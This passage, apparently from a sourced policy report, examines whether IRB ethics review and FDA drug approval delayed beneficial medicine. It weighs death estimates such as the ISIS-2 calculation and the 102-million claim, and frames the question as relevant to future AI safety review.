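# Did bioethics oversight slow beneficial medicine, and what does that imply for AI safety review?

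## What are the gates that medicine must pass, and why were they built?

In the United States, an ethics board must approve most research on human subjects before it starts, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) must approve a drug before a company sells it. Occasionally, scientists have also agreed to a moratorium, a pause on a whole line of research, or governments have imposed one. Most of these arrangements took their present shape in the 1960s and 1970s, after scandals. Critics argue that the resulting delays have killed more people than the rules have saved. Defenders answer that the rules do protect people, but that this benefit is harder to count. Governments are now working out how to review the most capable AI models, and people on both sides of the debate over AI review cite medicine.

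In this report, a gate is any rule that forbids a study or product until someone with authority approves it. Medicine has several gates, run by different people for different reasons.

### One drug, from laboratory to pharmacy

A company with a molecule that lowers blood pressure in rats can spend years on laboratory and animal work without asking the FDA for anything, but it must go to the FDA before it gives the drug to a person.

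The company must then send FDA an Investigational New Drug application (IND). According to FDA's patient guide *Step 3*, the application includes animal and toxicity data, manufacturing details, the trial plan, any earlier human results and information about the investigator. FDA staff have 30 days to review it. They can let the trial begin or impose a clinical hold, which bars it from starting or continuing until the company fixes stated problems. Grounds for a hold include unreasonable risk to the volunteers, unqualified investigators and misleading material for participants. FDA describes holds as rare.

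FDA's review takes 30 days, but preparing for it takes much longer. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), FDA's parent department, wants to win early trials back from China and Australia. According to its plan, *Operation Trialblazer* (2026), an average of 380 days passes between a company's request for a preliminary meeting with FDA and the arrival of its IND. HHS blames part of this on FDA, saying the agency did not make its requirements clear, so companies ran tests it had not asked for. FDA believes clearer requirements could save six to twelve months, though that is a forecast by the people promoting the reform. In September 2026, FDA (2026) opened a pilot in which research institutions help companies prepare the file and agency staff review it piece by piece before formal submission, which is still followed by the 30-day review.

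The trial also needs approval from an institutional review board (IRB), which other countries call a research ethics committee. HHS estimates that IRB approval and contract negotiation can add up to 13 months before the first patient enrolls. That figure includes budget negotiations between hospitals and companies, so it doesn't measure the delay from ethical review alone.

Testing then runs in phases, for which FDA gives these typical figures:

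| Phase | People | Length | Share of drugs that move on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 to 100 | Several months | About 70% |
| 2 | Up to several hundred | Several months to 2 years | About 33% |
| 3 | 300 to 3,000 | 1 to 4 years | About 25–30% |

In phase 1, researchers look for the dose people can tolerate, often in healthy volunteers. Phase 2 enrolls patients with the disease and yields more safety data, but the groups are too small to settle whether the drug helps. Phase 3 tests that in the pivotal trials, among others. These are the large controlled studies on which an approval mainly rests. Multiplying the shares in the table shows that about six or seven of every 100 drugs that enter phase 1 get past phase 3. Most of the others drop out because the results are disappointing or the company gives up on them, rather than because an official refuses them.

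If the blood-pressure drug gets through its trials, the company files a New Drug Application with everything it has learned, including unfavorable results. FDA takes up to 60 days to decide whether the application is fit to review. According to FDA's *Step 4*, the review team then has six to ten months. Physicians, statisticians and pharmacologists each review their own part of the application, while inspectors visit trial sites to look for fabricated or withheld data. A senior official makes the decision. Hard cases may go to an advisory committee of outside experts, including a patient representative.

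The number of pivotal trials the company needs is changing. FDA traditionally asked for two. In *One Pivotal Trial, the New Default Option for FDA Approval*, Prasad and Makary (2026) pointed out that Congress has allowed approval on one trial plus confirmatory evidence since 1997, and argued that one trial should be the normal requirement. Makary had announced this plan in 2025 as FDA commissioner. FDA published draft guidance on single-trial approval in June 2026, as Eglovitch (2026) reported in *HHS and FDA propose clinical trial reforms to expedite drug development*.

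Testing continues after approval. Companies may run phase 4 studies in several thousand patients, and FDA carries out post-market monitoring, the collection of evidence of harm after a product is in use. This stage is not a gate in the sense above, since patients are already taking the drug. It exists because trials miss rare harms. If a side effect affects one user in 10,000, the chance of seeing at least one case in a large phase 3 trial would be only about one in four, even if all 3,000 participants took the drug.

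FDA's formal review periods add up to roughly nine to thirteen months for a drug, while the trials take about two to seven years. Arguments about drug approval are therefore mostly about how much testing to require, and only in small part about how fast officials review the results.

### Three levels of ethics review

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, counted about 2,300 IRBs in the country. According to GAO's *Institutional Review Boards* (2023), a board has at least five members of varied backgrounds, and nobody may review a study in which they have a conflicting interest. The members check that the researchers have minimized the risks, will choose subjects fairly and will tell people enough for them to decide whether to take part. They can approve the plan, require changes or reject it.

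How much oversight a study gets depends on its risk. The dividing line is "minimal risk", which means that any harm is no more likely or severe than the harms people face in daily life or in a routine medical or psychological examination.

Exempt research is minimal-risk work in categories that the regulations list. Examples from the Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank that campaigns to let researchers choose their own board, include anonymous surveys and the analysis of publicly available data. The label is a little misleading because, under federal guidance, someone other than the investigator should decide whether a study qualifies. A researcher with an anonymous questionnaire may therefore still have to wait for an office to decide.

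Expedited review covers other minimal-risk studies in listed categories, such as those that collect cheek swabs or modest amounts of blood. One experienced board member can review these studies. Studies that fall only under the general federal rules usually need no yearly re-review, but the FDA still requires it for research on the products it regulates.

Full board review is for studies above minimal risk and for investigational drugs. A majority of the members must meet, including at least one non-scientist, and they must review the study again at least once a year while it runs. Every trial that tests a treatment on people needs this review, including the trial of the blood-pressure drug. Months of review delay a survey as well as a first-in-human drug trial, but the board has far more to check in the drug trial.

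Federal law requires board review only for studies that HHS and certain other agencies support, and for studies of products that FDA regulates. A privately funded test of a new surgical technique can fall outside both categories, as GAO notes, although a board may review it anyway.

### The scandals behind the ethics boards

In 1966 Henry Beecher, an anesthesiologist at Harvard, published an article in the *New England Journal of Medicine* describing 22 studies that had endangered their subjects, in most cases with no sign that the subjects had knowingly agreed. Many of the researchers worked at leading hospitals and universities. Beecher did not name them, and he trusted conscientious investigators more than new rules.

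One of the 22 took place at Willowbrook State School, a New York institution for children with intellectual disabilities. From the mid-1950s, researchers there deliberately infected newly admitted children with hepatitis to study the disease and ways to prevent it. Parents had signed consent forms, and the researchers argued that hepatitis was so common at the school that most of the children would have caught it anyway. Critics replied that the consent meant little because the research ward was at times the only one with room for a new child.

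Congress acted in response to an older case. In 1932 the US Public Health Service, working with the Tuskegee Institute in Alabama, began recording the natural course of syphilis in hundreds of African American men, some of whom had the disease. By 1943 penicillin was the standard treatment, but GAO recounts that the infected men were not offered it until the Associated Press exposed the study in 1972. Researchers have since tried to measure how the episode affected trust in medicine.

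Two years later, in 1974, the National Research Act required institutions that sought federal health money for research on human subjects to set up an IRB. The Public Health Service had already required committee review from its own grantees since 1966, though people often date ethics review from the 1974 law. The agency's own study at Tuskegee continued after the 1966 requirement, and in 1969 a panel of physicians convened by the government reviewed the study and recommended that it continue. This makes 1974 an imprecise dividing line for comparing medicine before and after ethics boards.

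The Act also created a national commission, which published the Belmont Report in 1979. It set out three principles:

- Respect for persons means honoring people's own decisions and protecting those less able to decide freely, such as prisoners. Informed consent follows from it.
- Beneficence means shielding subjects from harm and, where there is risk, making the possible benefits as large and the possible harms as small as one can. Boards apply it when they weigh risks against benefits.
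- Justice means sharing out the burdens and benefits of research fairly, so that researchers do not keep recruiting the same people because they are easy to reach.

The Tuskegee study had violated all three principles. Beneficence is the most relevant to the argument over delay, because critics of slow review can appeal to it as readily as defenders can. The regulations require boards to consider the importance of the knowledge a study may produce, but they don't require boards to count the harm that another month of waiting does to patients outside the study.

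FDA adopted its own IRB and consent rules in 1981, which extended oversight to privately funded drug trials. In 1991 HHS and other federal agencies adopted a shared regulation, the Common Rule, which the Office for Human Research Protections (OHRP) now enforces for health research. HHS began asking for comments on the rule's first major overhaul in 2011, published the revised text in January 2017 and brought it into force in stages between 2018 and 2020. The revision widened the exempt categories, dropped yearly re-review for certain minimal-risk studies and required most studies run at more than one institution to use a single IRB. The government shared some of the concern about slowness, since its stated aims included reducing "burden, delay, and ambiguity for investigators".

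### Thalidomide and proof that a drug works

Drug approval has a separate history. In 1937, Elixir Sulfanilamide, a liquid medicine made with a poisonous solvent, killed about a hundred Americans. The next year Congress required companies to show FDA that a new drug was safe. A company could normally start selling the drug without explicit approval if FDA raised no objection within 60 days.

In September 1960 the Merrell company applied to the Food and Drug Administration to sell thalidomide, a sedative already popular in West Germany, where pregnant women also took it for nausea. The application went to Frances Kelsey, a physician and pharmacologist who had just joined the agency. She thought the evidence of safety was weak and kept returning the application as incomplete, which restarted the review period each time. Late in 1961 doctors in Germany and Australia linked the drug to babies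 born with missing or shortened limbs. The usual estimate is about 10,000 such births worldwide. The United States had only a small number, some of them because Merrell had given tablets to more than a thousand doctors as an experiment, with very little supervision.

Congress responded with the Kefauver-Harris amendments of 1962. Companies now had to prove that a drug was effective as well as safe, using adequate and well-controlled studies. A lack of objection from FDA no longer counted as approval. The law also tightened control over testing in people and required investigators, with some exceptions, to obtain consent, so the IND gate also took its modern form in response to thalidomide.

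FDA's critics emphasize how poorly the 1962 law's requirement to prove efficacy fit the thalidomide disaster. Thalidomide was unsafe, and the existing safety rule had kept it off the American market. It worked as a sedative, so a requirement to prove efficacy would not, on its face, have stopped it. Defenders can reply that the old rule held only because one reviewer was stubborn, and that the loose distribution of tablets exposed a real gap in regulation. Economists have argued ever since about how the 1962 law affected the supply of new drugs.

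### Two kinds of error

Ethics boards and moratoria are forms of bioethics oversight, which governs whether researchers may do a particular thing and on what terms. Drug approval is product regulation, in which officials decide whether the evidence justifies selling a drug. Critics accuse both of causing deaths through delay, but they may be right about only one, so we can't use evidence that the FDA delayed a heart drug to judge ethics boards.

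A gate can let through something harmful or useless, such as a dangerous trial or a drug like thalidomide (wrongful approval), or hold back something good (wrongful delay). Asking for more evidence tends to reduce wrongful approvals and increase wrongful delays. But reducing delay doesn't always increase wrongful approvals. If 30 hospitals each review the same trial plan and 29 of the reviews add nothing, dropping those 29 saves time without reducing protection.

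The two errors also differ in how visible their victims are. A child harmed by thalidomide could be identified and photographed. When a patient died of a heart attack the year before a useful drug arrived, no one could tell that the drug might have saved them.

A fair judgment of a gate has to start with the delay that the gate itself caused. Suppose the blood-pressure drug reaches pharmacies nine years after the first experiment on rats and then saves 1,000 lives a year. The gate's share of the delay excludes time spent on trials the company would have run anyway, on contracts and on finding patients, so blaming the gate for 9,000 deaths would overstate its effect.

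The benefit lost during that remainder depends on what treatment patients had in the meantime. If an older pill did nearly as well, the loss is the difference in benefit between the two pills.

This has to be weighed against the harm prevented, and the calculation must include the roughly 93 in every 100 drugs that never get past phase 3. Nobody knew at the start which drugs would turn out well. Some of the prevented harm goes unrecorded because researchers and companies do not propose what they expect a reviewer to reject.

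All of these quantities depend on what would have happened without the gate, and other checks would usually have remained. IFP points out that most prominent medical journals require IRB approval. Hospitals also have their own rules, and injured patients can sue. Repealing the legal requirement would therefore leave some of the delay and some of the protection in place.

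## What is the invisible-graveyard argument, and how are its deaths counted?

Critics say that medicine's gates have filled an invisible graveyard with people who died because a treatment that would have saved them came too late, and whom nobody can name. The economist Alex Tabarrok made the phrase popular. In FEE's *A Deadly Caution* (2015), an article for the free-market Foundation for Economic Education, Tabarrok wrote that newspapers tell the stories of people harmed by a bad drug, but when the FDA fails to approve a good one "the bodies are buried in an invisible graveyard". Some people now make the same argument about holding back AI models. In steps, it runs:

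1. If a treatment saves lives, people die for every month that it comes late.
2. Nobody can identify them, because they died of an ordinary disease and might have died anyway.
3. The press and Congress blame officials when an approved drug hurts people, and rarely when a good drug is slow to arrive.
4. Officials try to avoid blame.

It follows that officials will demand more evidence, and take longer, than they would if both kinds of death weighed on them equally.

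Once we know that a treatment works, the claim that delaying it kills people is close to arithmetic, but officials have to decide before anyone knows. Even if the argument is right that officials lean towards caution, they could still prevent more deaths than they cause, particularly if companies push hard the other way. We have to count deaths to find out whether an approval requirement causes more than it prevents, and published counts range from 60 deaths a year in one country to 102 million in total.

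### From a broken window to the FDA

The idea is older than drug regulation. In *What Is Seen and What Is Not Seen* (1850), the French economist Frédéric Bastiat described a shopkeeper whose son breaks a window. Onlookers watch the glazier earn six francs and decide the accident was good for trade. They overlook the shoes or the book the shopkeeper would have bought with the money, because that sale never happened.

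Economists applied this reasoning to the FDA after a 1962 law required companies to prove their drugs worked. Sam Peltzman concluded in 1973 that patients had lost more from getting new drugs later than they had gained from avoiding ineffective ones. Other critics collected examples of delayed drugs, especially beta-blockers, heart drugs that Europeans had years before Americans.

Tabarrok and another economist, Daniel Klein, later built a website around the argument. One of its pages, *Why the FDA Has an Incentive to Delay the Introduction of New Drugs*, argues that a wrongful approval tends to be corrected because patients take the drug and the harm comes to light. After a wrongful refusal, nobody takes the drug, so there is no evidence that the refusal was a mistake. Klein and Tabarrok would accept hundreds of extra deaths from bad drugs if faster approval saved thousands of people. But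 they concede in *Theory Evidence and Examples of FDA Harm* (2020) that the number of lives lost to the post-1962 rules is difficult to estimate.

Others have applied the argument to ethics boards. In *Ethics as if Your Life Depended on It*, Pearce (2026) objects that board members decide what risks are acceptable for dying patients, although the members will not die if the research waits. But much of Pearce's evidence on deaths concerns drug approval: Peltzman's study, and drugs that reached China, Japan or Europe later than the United States. Ethics boards did not cause those lags. After two critics replied, Pearce made the narrower claim that boards are one of several contributors to delay, in *Responses to Commentaries on "Ethics as if Your Life Depended on It"* (2026).

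### Who gets blamed

In *The Invisible Graveyard*, Pandolfi quotes Alexander Schmidt, FDA commissioner in the mid-1970s, as saying that Congress had never investigated the agency for failing to approve a drug. This complaint soon became outdated. In 1980 the GAO sent Congress a report whose title called FDA approval "a lengthy process that delays the availability of important new drugs". In October 1988 about a thousand AIDS activists protested at the agency's headquarters to demand experimental treatments, and that month the FDA issued rules to speed up drugs for life-threatening illnesses.

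Those activists knew which disease they had and which drugs they wanted. People who will have a heart attack in three years don't know it yet, so they can't protest. The blame asymmetry should therefore be strongest for sudden illnesses and for patients who aren't organized.

*Reputation and Power* (2010), by the political scientist Daniel Carpenter, is the fullest account of how the FDA approaches this. Carpenter traces much of the agency's power to its reputation among scientists, doctors, companies and politicians. A harmful approval damages that reputation for years, and the agency can't undo the harm. But it can end a delay at any time, and it learns more about the drug while it waits. An agency that wants to protect its reputation therefore has good reason to wait.

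Concern for its reputation can also lead the FDA to act faster. In a 2002 study, Carpenter found that the agency approved drugs more quickly when the disease had a wealthy patient organization and plenty of press coverage. This supports the claim that officials respond to blame, but it counts against the idea that nobody ever blames the agency for delay.

The victims of bad approvals can be invisible too. In *Deadly Overcaution*, the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, complained that defenders of the FDA always go back to thalidomide. Thalidomide's victims stood out because babies are rarely born with missing limbs. The painkiller Vioxx raised the risk of heart attacks, which are common, so for most of the patients who died, nobody can say whether the drug was to blame. Sinn, in *Ubiquitous Pragmatic Trial Impact Analysis*, estimates that Vioxx caused 38,000 to 55,000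 deaths over five years.

Ethics boards face a more direct version of the same incentive. According to a book review in City Journal, the magazine of another free-market think tank, the federal office that oversees the boards can freeze research across a whole institution. A board therefore risks all its colleagues' work by approving one bad study, but annoys only one research team by delaying a good one.

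### ISIS-2, the worked example

The best-documented attempt to count the deaths concerns one trial, the Second International Study of Infarct Survival (ISIS-2). Between 1985 and 1987, it enrolled about 17,200 people with suspected heart attacks in 16 countries. They received streptokinase (a drug that dissolves clots), aspirin, both, or neither. The two drugs together cut deaths from heart and blood-vessel disease over the next five weeks by 42%.

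Britain supplied about 6,000 of the patients and the United States about 400. British doctors could obtain consent by mentioning to patients that they would be taking part in research, without saying what the research was. American patients had to sign a 1,750-word form covering risks, benefits, side effects and their rights. A healthy person would need about seven minutes to read it, and these patients had suspected heart attacks.

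Rory Collins and Richard Peto, who helped run the trial, and their colleague Richard Doll blamed the American consent rules for the difference. In 1992 they estimated that the rules had delayed the results by six months and caused "at least a few thousand unnecessary deaths" worldwide.

Simon Whitney, a physician, and Carl Schneider, a law professor, extended this into a general method in *A Method to Estimate the Cost in Lives of Ethics Board Review* (2011):

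*deaths from delay = eligible patients per month × fall in mortality × months of delay × rise in use*

They filled in the terms for the United States as follows:

- Hospitals admitted about 760,000 heart-attack patients in 1987. In data from the mid-1990s, 31% of such patients were suitable for clot-dissolving drugs. That makes 235,600 people a year, or 19,633 a month.
- Mortality fell by 5.6 percentage points, which is 56 fewer deaths for every 1,000 patients treated.
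- The trial recruited 177 patients a month in Britain, 12 in the United States and 322 everywhere else. Had the United States also managed 177, enrollment would have taken about 25 months instead of 33.5, a saving of eight months.
- Before the results came out, at most 1% of eligible patients were getting the drugs. By 1998 the share was 76%, so use rose by 75 points.

The product is about 6,600 deaths. *Is research ethics regulation really killing people?* (Hunter, 2015) gives the published total as 6,538, and rounding probably explains the difference.

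Doctors take up a new treatment slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again as the last holdouts adopt it. Whitney and Schneider use a figure from 1998 for a delay in the 1980s because they assume that a delay in the results shifts this whole curve later. The lost treatment is then the area between the early curve and the late one, which is roughly the length of the delay times the rise in use.

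The answer depends heavily on the inputs:

| Case | Delay | Fall in mortality | Rise in use | US deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low inputs | 6 months | 4.5 points | 68% | about 3,600 |
| Central inputs | 8 months | 5.6 points | 75% | about 6,600 |
| US recruits at Britain's rate per head | 20 months | 5.6 points | 75% | about 16,500 |

The 20-month case adjusts for the larger American population. Britain enrolled 3.1 patients a month per million people. At that rate, the United States would have enrolled 748 a month and finished the trial 20 months sooner. City Journal puts the deaths at 3,600 to 10,000. Even with the other inputs at the top of their ranges, reaching 10,000 requires a delay of about ten months.

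The fall in mortality used in the estimate may be slightly too large. In the trial's own report, 13.2% of patients who got neither drug died, compared with 8.0% of those who got both. Using that 5.2-point difference would lower the central estimate to about 6,100, a small change compared with the uncertainty about the delay.

### Was it the consent form?

Whitney and Schneider thought Collins's explanation plausible but said they could not prove how much delay the American rules had caused.

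Britain is a demanding standard of comparison because researchers in Oxford ran the trial and knew the British hospitals. The 14 countries other than Britain and the United States each recruited an average of 23 patients a month. If the United States had matched that average, the trial would have finished less than a month sooner, and the formula would give about 600 deaths. Most of those countries were far smaller than the United States, so American recruitment was still strikingly poor, but the consent form may not be the only reason.

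American cardiologists also had other trials to join. Between 1986 and 1988, a federally funded study enrolled more than 3,000 heart-attack patients to test treatment with tPA, a newer clot-dissolving drug. Recruitment also depended on doctors' enthusiasm. According to a history in *The Aspirin Foundation Scientific Conference*, the published results of GISSI, an Italian trial of streptokinase, made doctors much less averse to trials, and recruitment into ISIS-2 rose.

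The formula also attributes all of the later rise in use to ISIS-2, though some of it would have happened on the same dates however fast the trial had recruited. GISSI had already given doctors some evidence for streptokinase, and the FDA approved tPA for heart attacks in November 1987, nine months before the ISIS-2 results appeared.

Hunter objects on different grounds, arguing that researchers owe patients an explanation whether or not a regulation requires one, so the time it takes to obtain proper consent should not be attributed to regulation. Few people today would defend enrolling a patient in an experiment without saying what it was. But a one-page form read aloud at the bedside might also have met that duty, so it is still fair to count any time lost because the form ran to 1,750 words.

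Quoting the 6,600 deaths against ethics boards creates another mismatch, because the figure measures the effect of slow recruitment under American consent rules and excludes the time researchers spent waiting for a board to approve the trial. Hunter redid the calculation with a 77-day wait, the average review time for applications in New South Wales in 2012, and got 2,087 deaths.

### What the count leaves out

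Whitney and Schneider called ISIS-2 unusual because few trials find a large drop in deaths from such a common disease. They left out any lives that ethics review saves, and said that a complete analysis should include them. They also declined to estimate how many deaths the whole system causes. To get that figure, they proposed applying the formula to every trial completed in a year that found a fall in mortality, and adding up the results. Failed trials would add nothing to the total, because delaying a useless drug causes no deaths.

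Some of the omissions make the estimate too low. It counts only American deaths, and many of the patients it excludes as unsuited to clot-dissolving drugs could have taken aspirin. Aspirin alone cut deaths by 23% in the trial and costs almost nothing.

Later writers have been less careful. Whitney went on to write a book about ethics boards, *From Oversight to Overkill*. According to a widely read review on the blog Astral Codex Ten, he argues in it that the stricter system since the 1990s prevents fewer than ten deaths a decade and causes tens of thousands. Reaching even 20,000 deaths a decade would require three trials as important as ISIS-2, each delayed as badly.

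### Sixty cancer deaths a year

An Australian team based its estimate on the national cancer death toll instead. For *Adverse effects of a multicentre system for ethics approval* (2007), Christie, Gabriel and Dear surveyed the 15 centers taking part in one cancer trial. Each application took about 12 hours to prepare, and a final answer took 70 days on average. About 36,000 Australians died of cancer each year, and survival was improving by a little over 1% a year, or about 360 lives. If trials produce that improvement and ethics review delays them by two months, a sixth of a year, then the delay leads to about 60 deaths a year.

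That is about one in 600 of the country's cancer deaths. The estimate is probably still too high, because it credits research with the whole improvement. Whitney and Schneider asked how much of the improvement came from other causes, and how much from research done abroad, which no Australian committee had delayed. Christie and colleagues also assumed that the wait for one trial was typical of all trials.

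Hunter has a broader objection, which would undermine both this estimate and the ISIS-2 one. Hunter argues that researchers work on other projects while they wait for approval, so they complete about the same amount of research and presumably save about the same number of lives. This is only partly right. If every trial in the country finished two months late, the country would still complete as many trials a year, but each result would reach patients two months later, and the people who fell ill in those two months would miss out. Hunter's point does hold where the wait for approval overlaps with another wait, for instance when a team applies early while it is still busy with its previous trial. Whitney and Schneider doubted that this happens much, because boards now want to see the finished plan, down to the wording of the advertisements.

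### The 102 million

In *The Continuous Evidence Generation Protocol*, Mike Sinn gives by far the largest figure. He estimates that testing delays since 1962 have contributed to 102 million deaths, with a range of 37 to 214 million. Sinn campaigns for a "decentralized FDA" under which patients could take a drug as trial participants once it had passed phase 1.

Sinn's paper on pragmatic trials, which are cheap trials run within ordinary care, contains the likely inputs to the headline figure. Drugs take 10.5 years on average from the start of phase 1 to approval. Subtracting 2.3 years for phase 1 leaves 8.2 years, which Sinn calls the efficacy lag. Modern medicines, including vaccines, save about 12 million lives a year. Multiplying that by 8.2 years gives about 98 million, so the headline figure was probably calculated roughly this way, by applying the ISIS-2 method to all of medicine at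 once.

The 12 million total includes medicines that the 1962 law could not have delayed for eight years. Vaccines account for 4.5 million of that total. According to Sinn's own notes, measles vaccination accounts for 61% of the lives that vaccines saved over the past half-century, and American regulators licensed the first measles vaccine in March 1963, five months after the law passed. Many of the children it saved lived in poor countries, where the obstacle was a lack of money and clinics rather than the FDA.

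Even without the law, some companies would have tested whether their drugs work before selling them, if only to persuade doctors and insurers. The 8.2 years also include the time those companies would have spent on testing anyway, which should not be counted as delay caused by the law.

Hindsight inflates the total further. Sinn counts delays to drugs that regulators eventually approved, as if doctors had known from the start which ones those would be. By the success rates in Sinn's own notes, 30.7% of drugs get through phase 2 and 58.1% of those that reach phase 3 win approval, so about 18 of every 100 drugs that enter phase 2 are approved. A doctor in 1970 with 100 drugs that had just passed phase 1, each tried on a few dozen people, could not have picked out those 18. If patients had chosen among the 100 at random, early access would have saved roughly 18 million people instead of 102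 million, with every other assumption unchanged. Some of the other 82 drugs would have done harm, and some patients would have given up a treatment that worked to try one that didn't. The range of 37 to 214 million doesn't account for any of this, because it reflects only uncertainty about the size of the inputs.

Sinn answers that very large, cheap trials would quickly distinguish good drugs from bad ones. Britain's RECOVERY trial did this, finding a life-saving Covid treatment in about 100 days. Its success is a strong argument for cheaper trials. But RECOVERY was itself a test of efficacy, and it needed a comparison group of patients who did not get the drug.

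## How much do ethics boards slow research?

American ethics boards typically take between three weeks and four months to approve a clinical trial. The delay they add is usually shorter, because hospitals negotiate contracts and run other checks at the same time. In one group of large heart trials, instant ethics approval would probably have brought the results forward by only a few weeks. But some researchers wait years for approval or give up.

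### How long approval takes

In a sample of 277 applications to ten large Veterans Affairs (VA) boards, approval took 112 days on average. An expert panel had set a goal of 60 days. The slowest board took about 100 days longer than the fastest for the same level of review.

Some institutions publish their own figures. Boston University's *IRB Review Times and User Satisfaction* (2026) covers July to September 2026, and Mount Sinai's *IRB Quarter 4 (Q4) Dashboard* covers the end of 2024. The table shows them alongside older figures from a single VA hospital.

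| Median days from submission to decision | Full board | Expedited | Exempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| A large VA hospital, 2009–2011 | 131 | 85 | 82 |
| Mount Sinai, late 2024 | 61 | 63 | – |
| Boston University, mid-2026 | 22 | 5 | 7 |

Boston's full-board figure comes from only nine applications, one of which took 109 days. Gaps this large are still hard to explain by differences in the research alone. At the VA hospital, even studies that qualified for exemption typically waited 82 days, and one waited 437. Exempt studies at the ten VA boards took about as long as those that needed full-board review, because a separate research committee also had to review them.

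In 2011 Laura Abbott and Christine Grady, of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), reviewed 43 studies of American boards and found that the boards varied widely in how they worked and what they decided. *Burdens on Research Imposed by Institutional Review Boards* (Silberman and Kahn, 2011) covers 52 studies of the time and money that review takes and the limits it puts on research. Boards that received the same trial plan sometimes asked for different changes, some of which conflicted. Some boards also contradicted federal guidance.

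Silberman and Kahn concluded that review does impose burdens that add nothing to the protection of participants. They thought the evidence too thin to estimate the size of these burdens or to guide reform. The one exception was studies run at several hospitals, where they thought repeated local reviews were probably wasteful. IFP cites the same 52 studies to support letting researchers choose their own board, which relies on the evidence more heavily than Silberman and Kahn thought justified.

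Average approval times also leave out the studies that researchers abandon. The psychiatrist who writes Astral Codex Ten once tried to check how often a questionnaire for bipolar disorder agreed with doctors' diagnoses. The ward already used the questionnaire, so the study only required keeping records. The board wanted patients to sign consent forms in pen, but the ward allowed them only pencils. Some months later the board asked for 27 changes, and the four doctors involved gave up.

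### Contracts and other committees

Goyal, Schibler and colleagues (2021), in *Assessment of North American Clinical Research Site Performance*, examined nine large heart trials that began between 2004 and 2012. The median site enrolled its first patient 255 days after it received the final trial plan. Ethics approval and the paperwork for shipping the drug together took a median of 132 days, and contracts took a median of 143.

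Those two stages ran at the same time. About half the sites signed their contract first and then typically waited another 30 days for approval. The other half got approval first and then waited another 46 days for the contract.

If every board had approved its trial instantly, sites in the first group would have opened about 30 days sooner, while sites in the second group would have gained nothing because they still had no contract. The average gain across both groups is about two weeks, or perhaps three or four, since some sites waited far longer than the median. It could be larger if hospital lawyers work slowly because they know the board will be slow too. In Hunter's version of the ISIS-2 calculation, a 77-day wait for approval led to 2,087 deaths. At the same rate, a three-week wait would lead to about 570.

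Ethics boards may also have to wait for other hospital committees to check biological safety, radiation, or which costs Medicare will cover. *A multisite study of performance drivers among institutional review boards* (Caligiuri, Allen and colleagues, 2017) analyzed 807 trials at five University of California campuses. At three campuses, 15% of trials needed three or more of these extra reviews and the median approval time was 58 days, compared with half of trials and 85 days at the other two. The paper also cites earlier work on 218 cancer trials, in which board approval took less than a quarter of the start-up time.

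In California, three of the 15 boards handled 30% of the studies but accounted for 82% of the unusually slow committee reviews. The campuses' board directors received monthly feedback on their data, and median approval time fell from 103 days in the first quarter to 62 in the third. Part of that drop is probably an artifact, because the sample included only trials that a board both received and approved during 2014. A trial submitted in August, for example, counted only if the board approved it by the end of December.

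### Incomplete applications

Researchers cause much of the wait. The University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) looked at its applications from 2010 to 2013 and found that staff had sent back more than 80% at least once for corrections. Waiting for the research team to reply took up nearly half of the total approval time. At the VA hospital in the table, slow replies from investigators accounted for 80% of the extreme delays.

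A team at Columbia University studied 33 applications that had needed at least two full-board reviews before they were approved in 2019, along with 244 that were approved faster. Most of the delays arose because researchers had not described their work adequately. Some consent forms were incomprehensible without medical training, and some applications left safety risks or the length of the study unclear. The lead author worked in the university's research-protection office, which may have made the team more inclined to fault researchers, but the team also criticized the boards. The boards' letters could be hard to understand, and some reviewers raised problems in the second or third round that they had missed in the first.

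Institutions can also make applications needlessly hard. IFP describes a rare-disease study that used only stored tissue samples and took 2.5 years to get approval. The university required the investigators to work through its own application writer, who took six months to produce a first draft. Contradictory edits followed, all routed through the same writer. When IFP described the study to an independent board, the board said it would almost certainly have exempted the study, in about seven days and for $1,105.

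### What boards ask researchers to change

The sociologist Charles Lidz and colleagues documented 104 reviews by 20 board panels at ten large medical institutions. According to *Reimagining Human Research Protections for 21st Century Science*, the panels asked for changes to the consent form in 88% of the reviews. In half of the reviews, the panel did not compare the study's risks with its benefits, though making that comparison is one of a board's main duties. In 21% of the reviews of studies above minimal risk, the panel did not discuss ways to reduce the risk. Some panels may have skipped these topics because the answers seemed obvious, but they still addressed consent forms more consistently than risks.

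The changes often make forms longer, and longer forms can leave people knowing less. Lynn Epstein and Louis Lasagna gave people consent forms of three lengths for the same hypothetical procedure. Astral Codex Ten reports that readers of the shortest form scored twice as high on a quiz as readers of the longest, and were less likely to overlook something in their own medical history, such as an allergy, that made the procedure dangerous for them. Even the longest form was shorter than the American form in ISIS-2. In a survey of 144 research subjects, most thought consent forms existed to protect the scientist and the institution from liability.

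Disputes over wording can delay harmless work. In 2009 the microbiologist Rob Knight wanted to rub a cotton swab on one person's skin and then on another's, to see how many bacteria moved across. He and his board argued for months because the board wanted the consent form to warn of smallpox, which vaccination had wiped out three decades earlier.

### The federal shutdowns

Sarah Babb, another sociologist, offers an explanation for this attention to paperwork in *Regulating Human Research*. According to IFP's summary of the book, boards gradually shifted from protecting participants to protecting their institutions from losing federal money.

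Until the late 1990s, most board members were unpaid faculty, and the federal office that oversaw them had little money or power. But from 1998 to 2002, by IFP's count, HHS stopped or limited federally funded studies at eight leading institutions, including Duke in 1999 and Johns Hopkins in 2001. Inspectors often objected to procedure, such as Duke's poor records of whether enough members had attended each meeting.

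Ellen Roche, a healthy volunteer in an asthma study at Johns Hopkins, died in 2001, after most of the suspensions. Astral Codex Ten misdates her death to 1998 and traces the crackdown to it. Duke's suspension lasted less than a week, so the same account overstates the damage when it describes the studies at the affected institutions as "all ruined". But administrators across the country saw what had happened to Duke, and a university that depends on federal grants would do a great deal to avoid even a week without them.

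Universities responded by hiring full-time compliance staff. At Northwestern, the board's staff grew from two people in the late 1990s to 45 in 2007. NIH's budget doubled between 1998 and 2003, so some growth was likely anyway, but that would not explain why the staff grew more than twentyfold.

More staff need not mean slower review. At the California campuses, applications moved faster where each staff member handled fewer of them and where more of the staff had professional certification. Babb objects to what institutions hired these people to do. If their job is to make sure that an inspector finds nothing wrong with the files, they have a reason to ask for one more correction and little reason to work quickly. This explanation fits the pattern that Lidz and colleagues observed, but it doesn't show how many days the change added.

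### Two halted studies

Critics of the system often cite two occasions when the federal office, OHRP, intervened in studies after local boards had let them begin. The delays therefore came from federal enforcement rather than from ordinary board review.

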